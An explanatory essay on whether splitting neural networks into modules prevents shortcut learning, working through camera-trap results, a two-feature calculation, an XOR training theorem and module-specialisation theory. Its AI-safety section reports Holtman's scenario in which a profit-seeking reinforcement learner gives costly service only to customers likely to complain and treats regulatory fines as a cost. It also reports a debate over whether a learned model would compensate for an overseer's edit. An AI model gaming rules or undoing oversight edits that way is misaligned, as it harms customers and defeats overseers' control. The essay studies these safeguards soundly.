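# Does splitting a neural network into separate components stop it learning spurious correlations?

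## What is a factorised network, and why might it resist shortcuts?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs match the labels on a set of examples, and the network can learn any pattern that improves the match. Some of these patterns are spurious correlations, which are associations between an input feature and the label that hold in the training data but not where people later use the model. The core feature is the one the designer wants the network to use to predict the label. A spuriously correlated feature becomes a shortcut when the network relies on it for that prediction.

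One proposed remedy is to build the model from several components, each with one job, instead of training a single network for the whole task. Whether this helps depends a good deal on the sense in which the components are separate.

### Cows, grass and the shifted test

Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a network may therefore seem to recognise cows perfectly and then fail on a cow somewhere else. Their example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. It labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for cows on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal.

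An invented example shows why training can favour the grass. Suppose half of a set of photographs show cows and half show camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. Suppose also that a network can identify the background without error, but identifies the animal's shape correctly only 90% of the time, whatever the background, because some animals are distant or half hidden. A rule based only on the background is right 95% of the time, and a rule based only on the animal's shape is right 90% of the time. Combining the cues doesn't improve accuracy, because the background is more reliable whenever they disagree. One reason models take shortcuts, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), is that the core feature can be noisier than the spurious one. It can also be harder to learn.

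An ordinary test uses photographs held back from the same collection, so the ground rule scores 95% again and its flaw goes unnoticed. In a shifted test, the spurious correlation is absent or reversed. If cows and camels appear equally often on both backgrounds, the ground rule drops to 50% while the animal rule stays at 90%. If the animals swap backgrounds, the ground rule drops to 5%.

Beery and colleagues ran a test of this kind with camera traps, which are fixed, motion-triggered cameras that photograph nearly the same background each time. They trained a classifier on fifteen kinds of animal at ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it at those sites and at nine new ones. It misclassified 19.06% of the images from familiar sites and 41.04% of those from new sites. A change in species probably does not explain the difference, because the overall mix of animals was similar. Cropping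 each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the error rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. The background evidently accounts for part of the gap, but new sites also have different lighting, and a rectangular crop still includes some of the ground. The problem has persisted in classifiers developed since 2018, and *WildIng* (2026) used images from the same work to study recognition across regions.

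Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. For a model that sorts photographs by habitat, the background is the core feature and the animal is spurious. The survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as those between birds and their habitats, from those created by careless data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds. More data of the same kind will not remove a correlation that exists in the world, and Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain opportunities for shortcuts.

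### Four ways to split a model

A monolithic network is one network that engineers train as a whole, with no part assigned a job in advance. A factorised network consists of components with separate parameters, each intended for one job, and each component is a module. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, give a compact version of the contrast. Their systems receive data x and a context c that says which rule applies. With the numbers 1 and 2, for instance, the context might call for addition (answer 3) or multiplication (answer 2). A monolithic system computes its answer as

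ŷ = f(x, c)

and a modular system with M modules computes

ŷ = p₁ŷ₁ + p₂ŷ₂ + … + p_Mŷ_M

where ŷₘ is the output of module m and pₘ is the weight that output receives. The designer hopes that one module will learn to add and another to multiply. Under joint training, which adjusts all modules at once on the error of the final output, nothing in the formula obliges them to.

This is a split by task, or by output, in which each module produces its own kind of answer. In the photographs, one module would identify the animal and another the ground. A split by input gives the modules different parts of the data, such as the pixels inside a box around the animal and the pixels outside it. A split by stage puts modules in sequence, so that a detector finds the animal and a classifier receives only what the detector passes on. The cropped camera-trap experiment comes close to this, except that people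 drew the boxes instead of a detector.

The remaining way to split a network is by the coordinates of its representation. An encoder turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the designer wants one number to track the animal and another to track the ground. A representation is disentangled if each coordinate tracks one underlying factor of the data. One shared encoder usually produces all the coordinates, so the network is factorised only in a loose sense. Mittal and colleagues also distinguish earlier work on disentangling, which tried to separate the variables that explain the data, from their own, which tries to separate the modules of the system.

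Whether a split prevents shortcuts depends mainly on whether it limits what each module receives. A classifier can't rely on the ground if it never receives it, but a module given the whole photograph can, whatever its intended job. A network's structure can also block a shortcut by making the unwanted rule impossible to learn, which takes more than having several parts. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, trained a small fully connected network, in which each unit has its own weight for each position in the picture, to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and could only guess once they no longer indicated the answer. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not have taken this shortcut because of its design.

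### Separate parameters, separate functions, independent outputs

People often call modules "independent", which can mean at least three things. Two modules have separate parameters if they share no adjustable numbers. They have separate functions if each does its own job and not the other's. Their outputs are statistically independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. An engineer can guarantee separate parameters through the design of the architecture, but separate parameters don't imply either of the other two properties. Much of the optimism about factorised networks comes from assuming that they do.

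Two modules with no shared parameters may both see the whole photograph, with one meant to detect cows and the other grass. If grass predicts the cow label well, both can become grass detectors. Specialisation, the degree to which a trained module does only its intended job, is then poor even though the parameters are separate. Mittal and colleagues show a related failure, in which one module never becomes active while another covers two rules.

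Suppose training yields a perfect cow detector and a perfect grass detector, with fully separate functions. In the invented collection above, their outputs still agree on 95% of the photographs, a correlation of 0.9, because cows and grass usually appear together there. Forcing the outputs to be uncorrelated would make at least one detector give wrong answers. Independent outputs are therefore a doubtful requirement when the factors themselves are correlated.

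Statistical independence also doesn't guarantee separate functions. If two independent quantities have bell-shaped (normal) distributions of the same width, their sum and difference are also independent, even though each mixes both originals. A test for independence therefore can't distinguish the original pair from the mixed pair.

### The principle of independent causal mechanisms

The best case for factorising starts from the world that produces the data. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, build on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the process behind a set of variables consists of autonomous modules, none of which informs or influences the others. A mechanism is the way one variable depends on its direct causes. Writing PAᵢ for the direct causes of Xᵢ, the joint distribution of all the variables is a product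 with one factor per mechanism:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) × … × P(Xₙ | PAₙ)

*Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning* (2022) gives two consequences: changing one factor does not change the others, and knowing one factor gives no information about another. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) notes that many of the variables will still be dependent even when all the mechanisms are independent. The related sparse mechanism shift hypothesis holds that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few factors.

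For the photographs, one plausible factorisation is

P(animal) × P(ground | animal) × P(image | animal, ground)

The middle factor describes where each animal tends to stand. Moving cows from pastures to beaches changes that factor but not the last one, because a cow's shape does not depend on where cows usually live.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose a model has one module for the animal's shape and another for the ground, and is given a photograph of a cow on sand. The shape module favours cow by 9 to 1, but the ground module favours camel by 19 to 1 because of how often camels appeared on sand in the training collection. The combined odds are 9 to 19, so the model gives cow a probability of about 32% and misclassifies the photograph. An engineer who knows that both animals now appear equally often on both backgrounds can replace the ground module with one that favours neither. This raises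 the probability of cow to 90% without retraining the shape module. In a monolithic network, the same knowledge is spread across the parameters, with no obvious part to replace.

Schölkopf and colleagues hope that a system facing a new environment may need to adapt only a few modules, and so should need fewer examples. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) adds that with a non-causal factorisation, the whole model needs fine-tuning. Counterfactual generative networks try to apply the idea by composing images from separate modules for shape, texture and background.

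The argument is sound if the modules line up with the mechanisms, but the principle describes how the world produces data, and splitting a network into parts does not by itself make those parts match the mechanisms. Even a correctly split model will label a cow on sand a camel until someone replaces the ground module. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) restates the result that disentangling from observations alone is provably impossible without suitable built-in assumptions, because infinitely many representations fit the observations equally well. Schölkopf and colleagues say that learning causal relations frequently requires data from several environments or the ability to intervene. Where modular systems have done better than monolithic ones, Mittal and colleagues caution that the reason may be easier optimisation rather than specialisation.

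### An example from AI safety: the Scientist AI

Some proposals for safer AI divide a system along similar lines. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. One intended use is as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and reject the action if the estimate is too high. Such a guardrail has to work in situations unlike its training data, where shortcuts fail.

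The design has two stages. A world model generates causal theories and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the observations well. An inference machine then estimates the probability of a possible answer to a question by averaging over the theories. Bengio and colleagues treat these as two learning tasks. The world model learns from observed data, while the inference machine could in principle learn entirely from synthetic data that the world model generates.

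They expect this to reduce the amount of real-world data the system needs, because describing how the world works takes less information than answering questions about it. They give the example of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although playing it well takes a large neural network. Synthetic data can also cover situations that are rare in real data but critical when the stakes are high. They also claim that the approach would be easier to interpret than a single large network and "would be likely to generalize better", partly because it separates the causal structure from the part that draws inferences from it.

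The claim about generalisation, which is the one relevant to the cows and grass example, is a prediction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried the methods for learning such theories only on narrow domains with short theories, and that model-based systems have generally done less well when they had to learn the world model. The two parts also depend on each other during training, because the inference machine learns from the world model's output and the world model may use the inference machine to estimate how well a theory fits the data. Bengio and colleagues warn that if the world model is overconfident, training a predictor on its simulations can amplify even rare errors. To guard against this, they propose keeping many weighted theories instead of settling on one. More recently, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and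 colleagues, 2026) makes the safety argument for a single Predictor, helped by an Explainer that proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to assess.

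## Why does splitting a network not remove a shortcut by itself?

A module meant to detect cows can learn to detect grass instead, and even a correctly split model can misclassify a cow on sand. Both failures result from ordinary training.

### The argument in four premises

Consider a network that engineers split into modules and train jointly on labelled examples. Four premises lead to the conclusion that the split leaves the shortcut available:

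1. Training adjusts the parameters only to reduce the error of the combined output.
2. Using the spuriously correlated feature reduces that error.
3. At least one module receives the feature in its input.
4. The error depends only on the combined output, so it is the same whichever module uses the feature.

Training therefore pushes any module that receives the feature towards using it, even a module intended for something else. The whole model may then rely on the shortcut, and the modules may also not perform their intended functions.

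The premises imply that separate parameters don't prevent the network from learning a shortcut. Training still may not end in one, because it may stop early or settle on a poor solution.

### An example with two features

Suppose the label y is +1 for half the examples and −1 for the other half. A core feature c, also +1 or −1, agrees with the label 80% of the time, and a spuriously correlated feature s agrees with it 95% of the time. The two features are independent given the label, so among examples with the same label, knowing c does not help predict s.

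Each feature then contributes its own evidence, and the contributions add up if they are expressed as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. For c this is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386, and for s it is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944. The best possible predictor computes the log-odds of y = +1 as

1.386c + 2.944s

The two features, s and c, disagree on 23% of the training examples. The predictor gives s more weight, so its answer always matches s. Its accuracy is 95% in training and 5% on a shifted test in which s is reversed. Including c changes only the predictor's confidence. It assigns its answer a probability of about 99% when the features agree and 83% when they disagree.

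The cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error in training, depends partly on the network's confidence. In this example the lowest achievable loss is 0.693 with neither feature, 0.500 with c alone, 0.199 with s alone and 0.160 with both. A network that makes the best use of c can still cut its loss by about two thirds by adding s.

In the cleanest split of this predictor, a "core" module receives only c, a "context" module receives only s, and the model adds their outputs. Training gives the core module the function 1.386c and the context module 2.944s. Each module specialises perfectly, but their sum is the same predictor as before, so it fails the reversed test in the same way. As with the ground module in the earlier example, someone who knows that s is unreliable can easily fix this.

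If both modules receive both features, the core module computes a₁c + b₁s and the context module computes a₂c + b₂s. The best combined predictor requires only that

a₁ + a₂ = 1.386 and b₁ + b₂ = 2.944

The core module's weight on s can take any value, including zero, as long as the context module's weight makes up the difference. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, does not tend to put all the weight on s in one module. A small change to b₁ affects the loss exactly as much as the same change to b₂, so both weights move by equal amounts at every step. If all the weights start at zero, each module ends up as 0.693c + 1.472s, and the core module on its own follows s just as the full model does. If the weights start at random values, the initial difference between b₁ and b₂ lasts throughout training, so the starting values determine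 how the weight on s is divided.

Training the modules separately doesn't help if both receive both features and learn from the same label. Each module then solves the original problem and learns 1.386c + 2.944s. Adding their outputs doubles the confidence without changing any answers.

Of these arrangements, only a module that receives just c and makes the prediction by itself stays accurate when s is reversed. It scores 80% on both tests, 15 points below the shortcut in training and 75 points above it after the reversal. Building this module requires knowing that s is the feature to hide.

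| Arrangement | Whole model, training | Whole model, s reversed | Core module alone, training | Core module alone, s reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 95% | 5% | – | – |
| Each module receives one feature, outputs added | 95% | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| Both receive both, trained jointly from zero | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Both receive both, trained separately on the label | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
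| Only c, used alone | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

### Design choices that break the argument

Each premise describes a choice that a designer could make differently. Instead of training everything on the final error, the designer can train a module on its own target and then freeze its parameters. For instance, a detector might learn from boxes that people drew around animals, so the later classifier's error never changes it. The choice of target matters, as the separately trained modules in the example show. A module trained to predict "cow" can still learn the shortcut if the ground also predicts that label.

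A designer can also restrict what each module receives. This is straightforward when c and s are separate numbers, but a photograph mixes the animal and the ground in one grid of pixels. More generally, Li (2022) points out in *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* that designers can intend modules for different factors, but if the model's input is entangled, each module's input may still carry a spurious influence from the other factors.

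Li suggests limiting the entropy of what each module passes on, where entropy measures the amount of information in a signal. This limit may remove a factor that contributes little to the prediction, but it is less useful against a strong shortcut, because the training error still determines which information gets through. In the example, c and s each take one bit to transmit. If a module trained on the label receives both and can pass on only one bit, the best signal to pass on is s, which supplies 0.71 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.28 for c.

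Attention has a similar weakness. An attention mechanism selects part of the input for each example and passes less to the next module. Li cautions that selecting a route for each example may not produce the fixed, sparse connections between variables that independent causal mechanisms require. If the final error also trains the selection, the mechanism may well select the grass.

Another option is to make the loss depend on which module uses the feature. Li reports that earlier work on whether models can handle new combinations of familiar parts reached a similar conclusion, that modular designs need additional regularisation (extra constraints during training) or prior knowledge. In the two-feature example, an engineer could add a penalty on b₁, the core module's weight on s. Training would then drive b₁ to zero, and the context module would carry the full weight of 2.944. The core module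 would no longer use s, but the combined predictor would still score 5% on the reversed test. The penalty helps only if someone then discards the context module, which is the idea behind methods that train one module to absorb a shortcut.

Finally, a designer can change the data so that the feature no longer reduces the error. Of 1,000 examples, s agrees with the label in 950 and disagrees in 50. If the designer keeps those 50 and a random 50 of the others, s carries no information about the label in the remaining 100 examples, while c still agrees with the label about 80% of the time. The best predictor for this set is 1.386c, whether the network is monolithic or factorised. But this procedure discards 90% of the data and requires someone to know the value of s for every example. Collecting new examples in which s disagrees with the label avoids discarding data, but still requires someone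 to know what s is.

### Why gradient descent often favours the shortcut

In the example, the shortcut is a better predictor than the core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that the problem can persist even when the core feature is perfect, although a network that had learned such a feature would have almost nothing to gain from the shortcut. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the version of gradient descent that uses a batch of examples at each step.

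Each input in this setting is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is always +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third number is the spuriously correlated feature, and the remaining numbers are random noise. The third number agrees with the label in a proportion 1 − λ of the training examples, where λ is less than one half. These examples form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group.

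The network has one layer of hidden units between input and output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces a negative sum with zero and multiplies the result by an output weight. Four units are enough to classify every example correctly, because the label equals

½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)

and two units can compute each absolute value. A perfect solution is therefore available to the network, and it does not use the third number at all.

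The third number is easier to learn than the XOR rule because it predicts the label on its own. The average of its product with the label is 1 − 2λ, or 0.9 if λ is 0.05. For x₁ and x₂ the same average is zero, because each is uninformative without the other. Early in training, when the outputs are close to zero, every batch therefore pushes the weight on the third number in the same direction, while the XOR rule has to develop from small chance alignments in the random starting weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that both features initially grow at a geometric rate, but that the spurious one has a large head start.

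The head start then reinforces itself. Once the weights on the third number are large, the network classifies the majority group correctly and with confidence. Those examples then contribute very little to further updates, so most of the data stops helping the network learn XOR. The minority examples still produce large errors, but there are too few of them to reverse the process. LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the growing spurious feature suppresses the growth of the XOR feature exponentially.

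The theorem covers networks with enough units, small starting weights and large batches. They are trained for about as long as they would need to learn XOR if the third number were pure noise. With high probability, their accuracy at the end of training approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group as d grows. Such a network would get nearly everything wrong on a test with the correlation reversed, even though a perfect rule was available.

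The theorem concerns a monolithic network, but it also applies to a simple factorised one. The network's output is the average of its hidden units' contributions. An engineer could assign half the units to a core module and half to a context module, give both modules the whole input and combine their outputs. The modules would have separate parameters, but the network would compute the same function and train in the same way. Since the proof covers every unit, the spurious feature would come to dominate in both modules.

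The result requires the minority share λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so λ must shrink towards zero as inputs get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for a fixed λ, but it is more encouraging. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, the weights on the third number first grew and then shrank when λ was large enough, and several units learned the XOR rule at around step 500. The network ended up with some units used for XOR and others for the spurious feature, which it never completely unlearned. This is a form of specialisation in an unsplit network, and it appeared when the correlation was weaker.

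They also analyse an idealised version with a single unit, in which the XOR feature eventually overtakes the spurious one. While it is still small, it grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.44 if the minority makes up 20% of the data and 0.09 if it makes up 1%, so the core feature grows roughly five times more slowly in the more skewed dataset. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a compatible experimental result, that a shortcut label became easier to learn when its correlation with the true label was made stronger. (NTK is the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical tool for analysing how networks train.) Both findings suggest that balancing the data can help even when it does not remove the correlation entirely. LaBonte and Muthukumar predict that discarding majority examples will slow the initial growth of the spurious feature.

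The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, inputs of +1s and −1s, fresh examples at every step, and one core feature and one spurious feature. Photographs contain many features of both kinds, and deeper networks may learn them in a different order. The theorem is best read as showing that a network can rely on a shortcut because it is easier to learn, even when it is the worse predictor.

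### Do modules compensate for one another?

People who discuss AI safety online have made a similar argument about agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach a goal. A designer may want separate modules for the goals, the model of the world and the planning, so that people can inspect or replace each one. They object that mixing these jobs is often more efficient. A world model can encode some preferences in how it sorts things into categories. If training also passes a signal from the goal module back to the planner, the planner will tend to encode information about the goals in its own learned behavior.

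Suppose engineers train a delivery robot's planner only with the goal of arriving quickly. Because the goal never changes during training, the planner may learn to choose the motorway regardless of what the goal module passes to it. If so, it will still choose the motorway when the engineers later change the goal to saving fuel. This argument is informal, but it has the same structure as the one about c and s. Joint training rewards a good final result regardless of which module holds the information that produced it.

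Some proposals for safer agents depend on avoiding this. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) considers a company that deals with its customers using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that bring a high reward, in this case profit. If the system's world model includes the market regulator, the system may learn to provide costly services only to customers who are likely to complain, and to treat fines as a cost of doing business. Holtman proposes editing the learned world model before the system uses it to score possible actions. Removing the regulator from the model would take away the system's incentive and ability to treat fines this way.

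A commenter on Holtman's forum post announcing the paper objected that if everything happens inside the same reinforcement learning architecture, the learned model will just compensate for the later edit. Holtman replied that compensation is not automatic, because the learning algorithm would have to build errors into the original model that exactly cancel the edit. That may not be possible if the edit overwrites the relevant part of the model. It would also require a feedback loop that pushes the original model towards those exact errors, even though the learning algorithm is also fitting that model to past observations.

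The two-feature example partly supports this reply. Suppose only the context module receives s, and an engineer inserts a step that halves the module's output. If joint training continues with that step in place, the module's weight on s doubles to 5.888, which restores the original predictor. If the step instead replaces the output with zero, no change to the module can undo it. But a core module that also received s could still learn the full weight of 2.944, so overwriting one module's output doesn't prevent compensation elsewhere. If the engineer makes the edit after training has finished, or trains the context module only on a separate target, the final error can't produce any compensation.

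Holtman mainly recommends a version of that last arrangement. He considers model-based reinforcement learning, in which the system learns a model that predicts how the world will change and then plans with it, the simplest way to suppress the feedback loop. If the world model is trained only to reduce prediction error, poor results from the edited version create no pressure to distort the original. He concedes that the loop can be harder to rule out in model-free systems, which learn to choose or score actions without such a detailed model, and that a deliberate attacker might defeat the safeguards.

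The reply is correct about compensation, and it shows that the four-premise argument depends on how engineers train the modules. It does not show that a world model will be free of shortcuts, because one trained only to predict will still use any correlation that improves its predictions. Removing one element can also leave traces of it elsewhere. Holtman acknowledges that this applies to a related design, in which the reward leaves out fines but the regulator probably has secondary effects that the model might still capture. He considers this tolerable because markets can withstand some gaming of the rules, but that defence would be weaker for a system in which rare failures do great harm.

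The commenter accepted that a suitable edit would leave no incentive to compensate, but said that models that learn from scratch sometimes spread a piece of knowledge across many parameters, which makes it hard to edit out. Showing that an edit has worked would therefore require testing how the system behaves, and neither side offered an experiment.

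## How cleanly must the inputs and outputs be divided between modules?

In the two-feature example, with one cue right 80% of the time and the other 95%, the core module was safe only if it never received the unreliable cue. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2023) analyzes less complete divisions, using tasks simple enough to solve exactly. The paper studies how networks handle new combinations of familiar things rather than shortcuts, but its tasks include inputs that predict the right answer on every training example and are useless on new ones, which is one kind of spurious correlation.

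### Reusable features and identifying features

In one version of the task, an agent has to reach one of eight objects. Three inputs, each +1 or −1, describe the object as large or small, square or circle, and red or blue. These properties have eight combinations, one for each object. Eight more inputs give the object's position, with the input for that position on and the other seven off.

The properties are reusable, because half of the objects are red and anything the network learns about red applies to every red object. The positions are identifying features, because each belongs to a single object. Jarvis and colleagues call the reusable features compositional and the identifying ones non-compositional. The agent's outputs divide in the same way into left or right turns, each of which copies one of the properties, and a memorised routine unique to the object.

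The full family has n properties, and therefore 2ⁿ examples, and k sets of identifying inputs. Each identifying input has the value r when it is on. Changing n, k or r makes either the reusable or the identifying features more prominent.

A network can predict a turn that copies the colour either by using the colour or by memorising which way to turn at each of the eight positions. Both rules, and any mixture of them, are perfect in training. But the memorised rule doesn't help with an object that was missing from the training data, because that object's position input was never switched on during training. This fault is milder than the one in the cow photographs, where relying on grass leads to the wrong answer.

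### Why the reusable part needs fewer examples

Jarvis and colleagues define success in terms of rank, which is the number of independent directions in which data vary. Let X and Y stand for all the inputs and outputs, and Ωₓ and Ω_y for the reusable ones. Systematic generalisation, by their definition, means identifying and learning a part of the dataset for which the matrices

E[ΩₓΩₓᵀ] and E[Ω_yΩₓᵀ]

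have lower rank than E[XXᵀ] and E[YXᵀ], the same matrices for the whole dataset. Each matrix records how strongly pairs of features vary together. A lower rank matters because a small sample of examples is more likely to cover every direction.

With three properties, the whole dataset has rank 8, because each object has its own position input. A network that must learn everything therefore needs to see all eight objects. The reusable part has rank 3, so three independent objects are enough. Three objects are independent unless two of them are opposites, such as a large red square and a small blue circle. If the objects are chosen at random, the second is not the opposite of the first with probability 6/7, and the third is not the opposite of either with probability 4/6, so three objects are enough 57% of the time. Four objects are too few only if they form two opposite pairs, which happens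 in 6 of the 70 possible selections, so four are enough 91% of the time and five are always enough.

The saving grows quickly with the number of properties. With ten properties, there are 1,024 examples, but the reusable part has a rank of only 10.

A network gains this advantage only if it learns the reusable part in isolation. Jarvis and colleagues trained simulated networks on three of the eight objects and tested them on the other five. A network with only properties as inputs and turns as outputs generalised to all five. When they added positions to the inputs and routines to the outputs, the network generalised badly, even on the turns. When they removed only the routines, the network still didn't rely solely on the properties, so the identifying inputs were enough to interfere with learning.

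### How a deep linear network learns

The networks in the theory are linear. They compute

ŷ = W²W¹x

where W¹ and W² are the weights of two successive layers. Such a network can represent only what a single layer could, but it learns differently, because the size of each layer's updates depends on the weights in the other.

A technique called singular value decomposition separates the relationship between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs, and training changes the strength of each one separately. If the network starts with small weights, the strength π of a mode at time t is

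π(t) = (λ/δ) / (1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀)) e^(−2λt/τ))

Here π₀ is the starting strength, λ measures how strongly the two patterns vary together in the data, and δ measures how much the input pattern varies. The constant τ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. The strength follows an S-shaped curve from π₀ up to λ/δ. It grows slowly at first because both layers' weights are small, then quickly, and levels off as the error disappears.

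Modes with a larger λ are learned sooner. One of the simulations used three properties, three sets of identifying inputs, one turn, one set of routines and r = 1. The formulas give λ values of 1.24, 0.41 and 0.22 for its three kinds of mode. The mode that produces the turn has the largest value and develops roughly three times as fast as the next. A deep linear network therefore learns the reusable output early. In a network without a hidden layer, the speed depends only on how much the inputs vary, so the outputs no longer affect the order in which modes are learned.

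### Three ways to wire the modules

The network learns the turn early from position as well as colour. In the training data, the position inputs of the red objects vary together with the colour, so the strongest mode includes both. Jarvis and colleagues measure the result by dividing the network's input-output matrix into four blocks, such as positions to turns, and taking the square root of the sum of squared weights in each. They then compare three arrangements.

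The monolithic network, which they call dense, has one hidden layer that receives every input and feeds every output. They prove that for every dataset in the family, a dense network that learns to predict turns from properties also predicts them partly from positions. Training with four alternatives to gradient descent changed how fast the network learned but not the mapping it learned, so the choice of training rule does not cause the problem.

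One improvement is to split the outputs, so that one module produces the turns and another produces the routines, while both still receive all the inputs. The turns module then no longer has to share its hidden layer with the routines. But it still receives the positions, which predict the turns perfectly, and Jarvis and colleagues prove that it will use them.

Only a full split works, where one module receives just the properties and produces just the turns, while the other receives the positions and produces the routines. No path then leads from the positions to the turns. An almost correct split helps much less. If some of the identifying outputs are in the same module as the turns, that module behaves much like the monolithic network.

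### How much of the answer comes from the identifying features

A short calculation shows the size of the effect. For the turn that copies the colour, let a be the weight on the colour. Let b be the size of the weight on each identifying input, with a sign that matches the colour of its object. The answer is right on every object if

a + krb = 1

Many values of a and b satisfy this equation. To see which ones training finds, consider a network without a hidden layer whose weights start at zero. The update to each weight is the error multiplied by the input, added up over the examples. All 2ⁿ objects contribute to a, but only one object contributes to each b, through an input of size r. So b is always r/2ⁿ times as large as a. Substituting this into the equation gives the share of the turn that comes from the identifying features:

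krb = kr² / (kr² + 2ⁿ)

This is also the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. With n = 3, k = 3 and r = 1, the colour has a weight of 8/11 and each identifying input a weight of 1/11. Three identifying inputs are on at a time, so together they supply 3/11, or about 27%, of the answer.

The equations for deep networks in the paper's appendices give the same figure. At the end of training, the squared weights from properties to the turn sum to 64/121 and those from identifying inputs to the turn sum to 24/121, which is 3/11 of the total. Splitting the outputs changes individual terms in the equations but not these final sums, so the share is still 3/11, while a full split reduces it to zero.

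All four blocks finish with the same values whether or not the outputs are split. The main text says that splitting the outputs removes the connection from properties to routines, but a formula in the appendix makes this connection greater than zero, and in this example it ends at exactly its value in the monolithic network. The split does remove the mode that the two tasks shared, so progress on the turns no longer guarantees progress on the routines.

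The share can be much larger or smaller than 27%. Doubling r to 2 raises it to 60%. The network would then turn the wrong way if someone paired a blue object with the position inputs of a red one, whereas at 27% it would still turn according to colour. With ten properties instead of three, and r back at 1, the share falls to 0.3%. The theorem rules out a perfectly clean mapping, but the contamination can still be too small to matter.

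The share becomes small because each identifying feature occurs in only one example. But if a recurring feature like grass matched the colour in every example and had the same scale, the minimum-norm solution would give it half of the answer, however many examples there were.

Even a moderate share causes errors on new objects. Suppose the network trains on four of the eight objects, chosen so that the three properties are uncorrelated among them. The same calculation, with 4 in place of 8, gives the identifying features 3/7 of the answer. The weights on the identifying features of the other four objects stay at zero, so the turn for those objects is only 4/7 of its proper size. Its sign is right, but the squared error is 0.18. A module that received only the properties would make no error.

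### A test with handwritten digits

To test whether the theory applies to nonlinear networks, Jarvis and colleagues took handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and placed three side by side to make a number between 0 and 999. Thirty of the network's outputs identified the digit in each of the three places. This knowledge is reusable because a 7 looks the same in any number. Another thousand outputs, one for each possible number, represented the memorised routines.

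One experiment compared a monolithic convolutional network with a split one, which had two parallel sets of convolutional layers, each with half as many filters. Each set led to one form of answer. Both sets received the whole picture, so the experiment tested divided outputs with a shared input, not the full split.

At first the two networks identified the digits in new pictures equally well. As training continued, the monolithic network's error on individual digits in the training pictures fell only once its error on whole numbers was low enough. It ended up generalising far worse than the split network, whose digit module kept its test error close to zero from early in training. These results are averages over ten runs. Neither network could identify whole numbers in new pictures, which is unsurprising, since the training pictures seldom contained the same numbers.

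Splitting also made the whole-number task harder to learn. Without the digit task to help shape the module's layers, even its training error stayed above about 40% of the starting value, no matter how long training lasted.

The benefit is larger than the linear theory would suggest, since in that theory dividing the outputs made no difference to the final weights. A linear network with enough hidden units can perform both tasks without compromise, but a convolutional network has a limited number of filters, and memorising whole numbers may degrade the ones that the digit task needs. That is a good reason to separate a task that rewards memorisation from one that should generalise. However, the pictures contained no feature planted to mislead the digit module, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether such a split would stop a network learning a shortcut.

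### A "red" module and a Ferrari logo

Jarvis and colleagues apply their conclusion to CLEVR, a dataset of simple rendered scenes used to test whether a model can answer questions about pictures. If a module is meant to detect red but a Ferrari logo appears in many of its training pictures, the module would not specialise in red, because the logo is an identifying feature that accompanies the colour.

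The labels can cause the same failure. If many of the red pictures have the label "car", the module will learn features that are typical of cars. When the system later uses the module to find a red ball, the module will look for signs of a car. They conclude that a module's training data should contain no consistent correlation except the one the designer wants it to learn. They add that a Ferrari detector would be perfectly useful if every picture in later use also contained a Ferrari. They did not train such a module, but the thought experiment extends the theory from identifying features to the recurring associations that cause most shortcuts.

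The requirement is hard to meet in practice. In the theory, Jarvis and colleagues assign every input and output to the correct module by hand, and they supply the properties and positions as separate numbers. They leave open how a system could find the right division itself. Neural module networks, which assemble small networks to suit each question, often use reinforcement learning to choose the arrangement, but Jarvis and colleagues do not examine how well this works.

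They also take the result to show that modularity is necessary for this kind of generalisation. That holds within their setting, where one model must produce both turns and routines and the training includes no added penalties. But the module that succeeds is an ordinary small network that never receives the positions. If the agent needed only the turns, a monolithic network given only the properties would do equally well.

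### Later work by the same group

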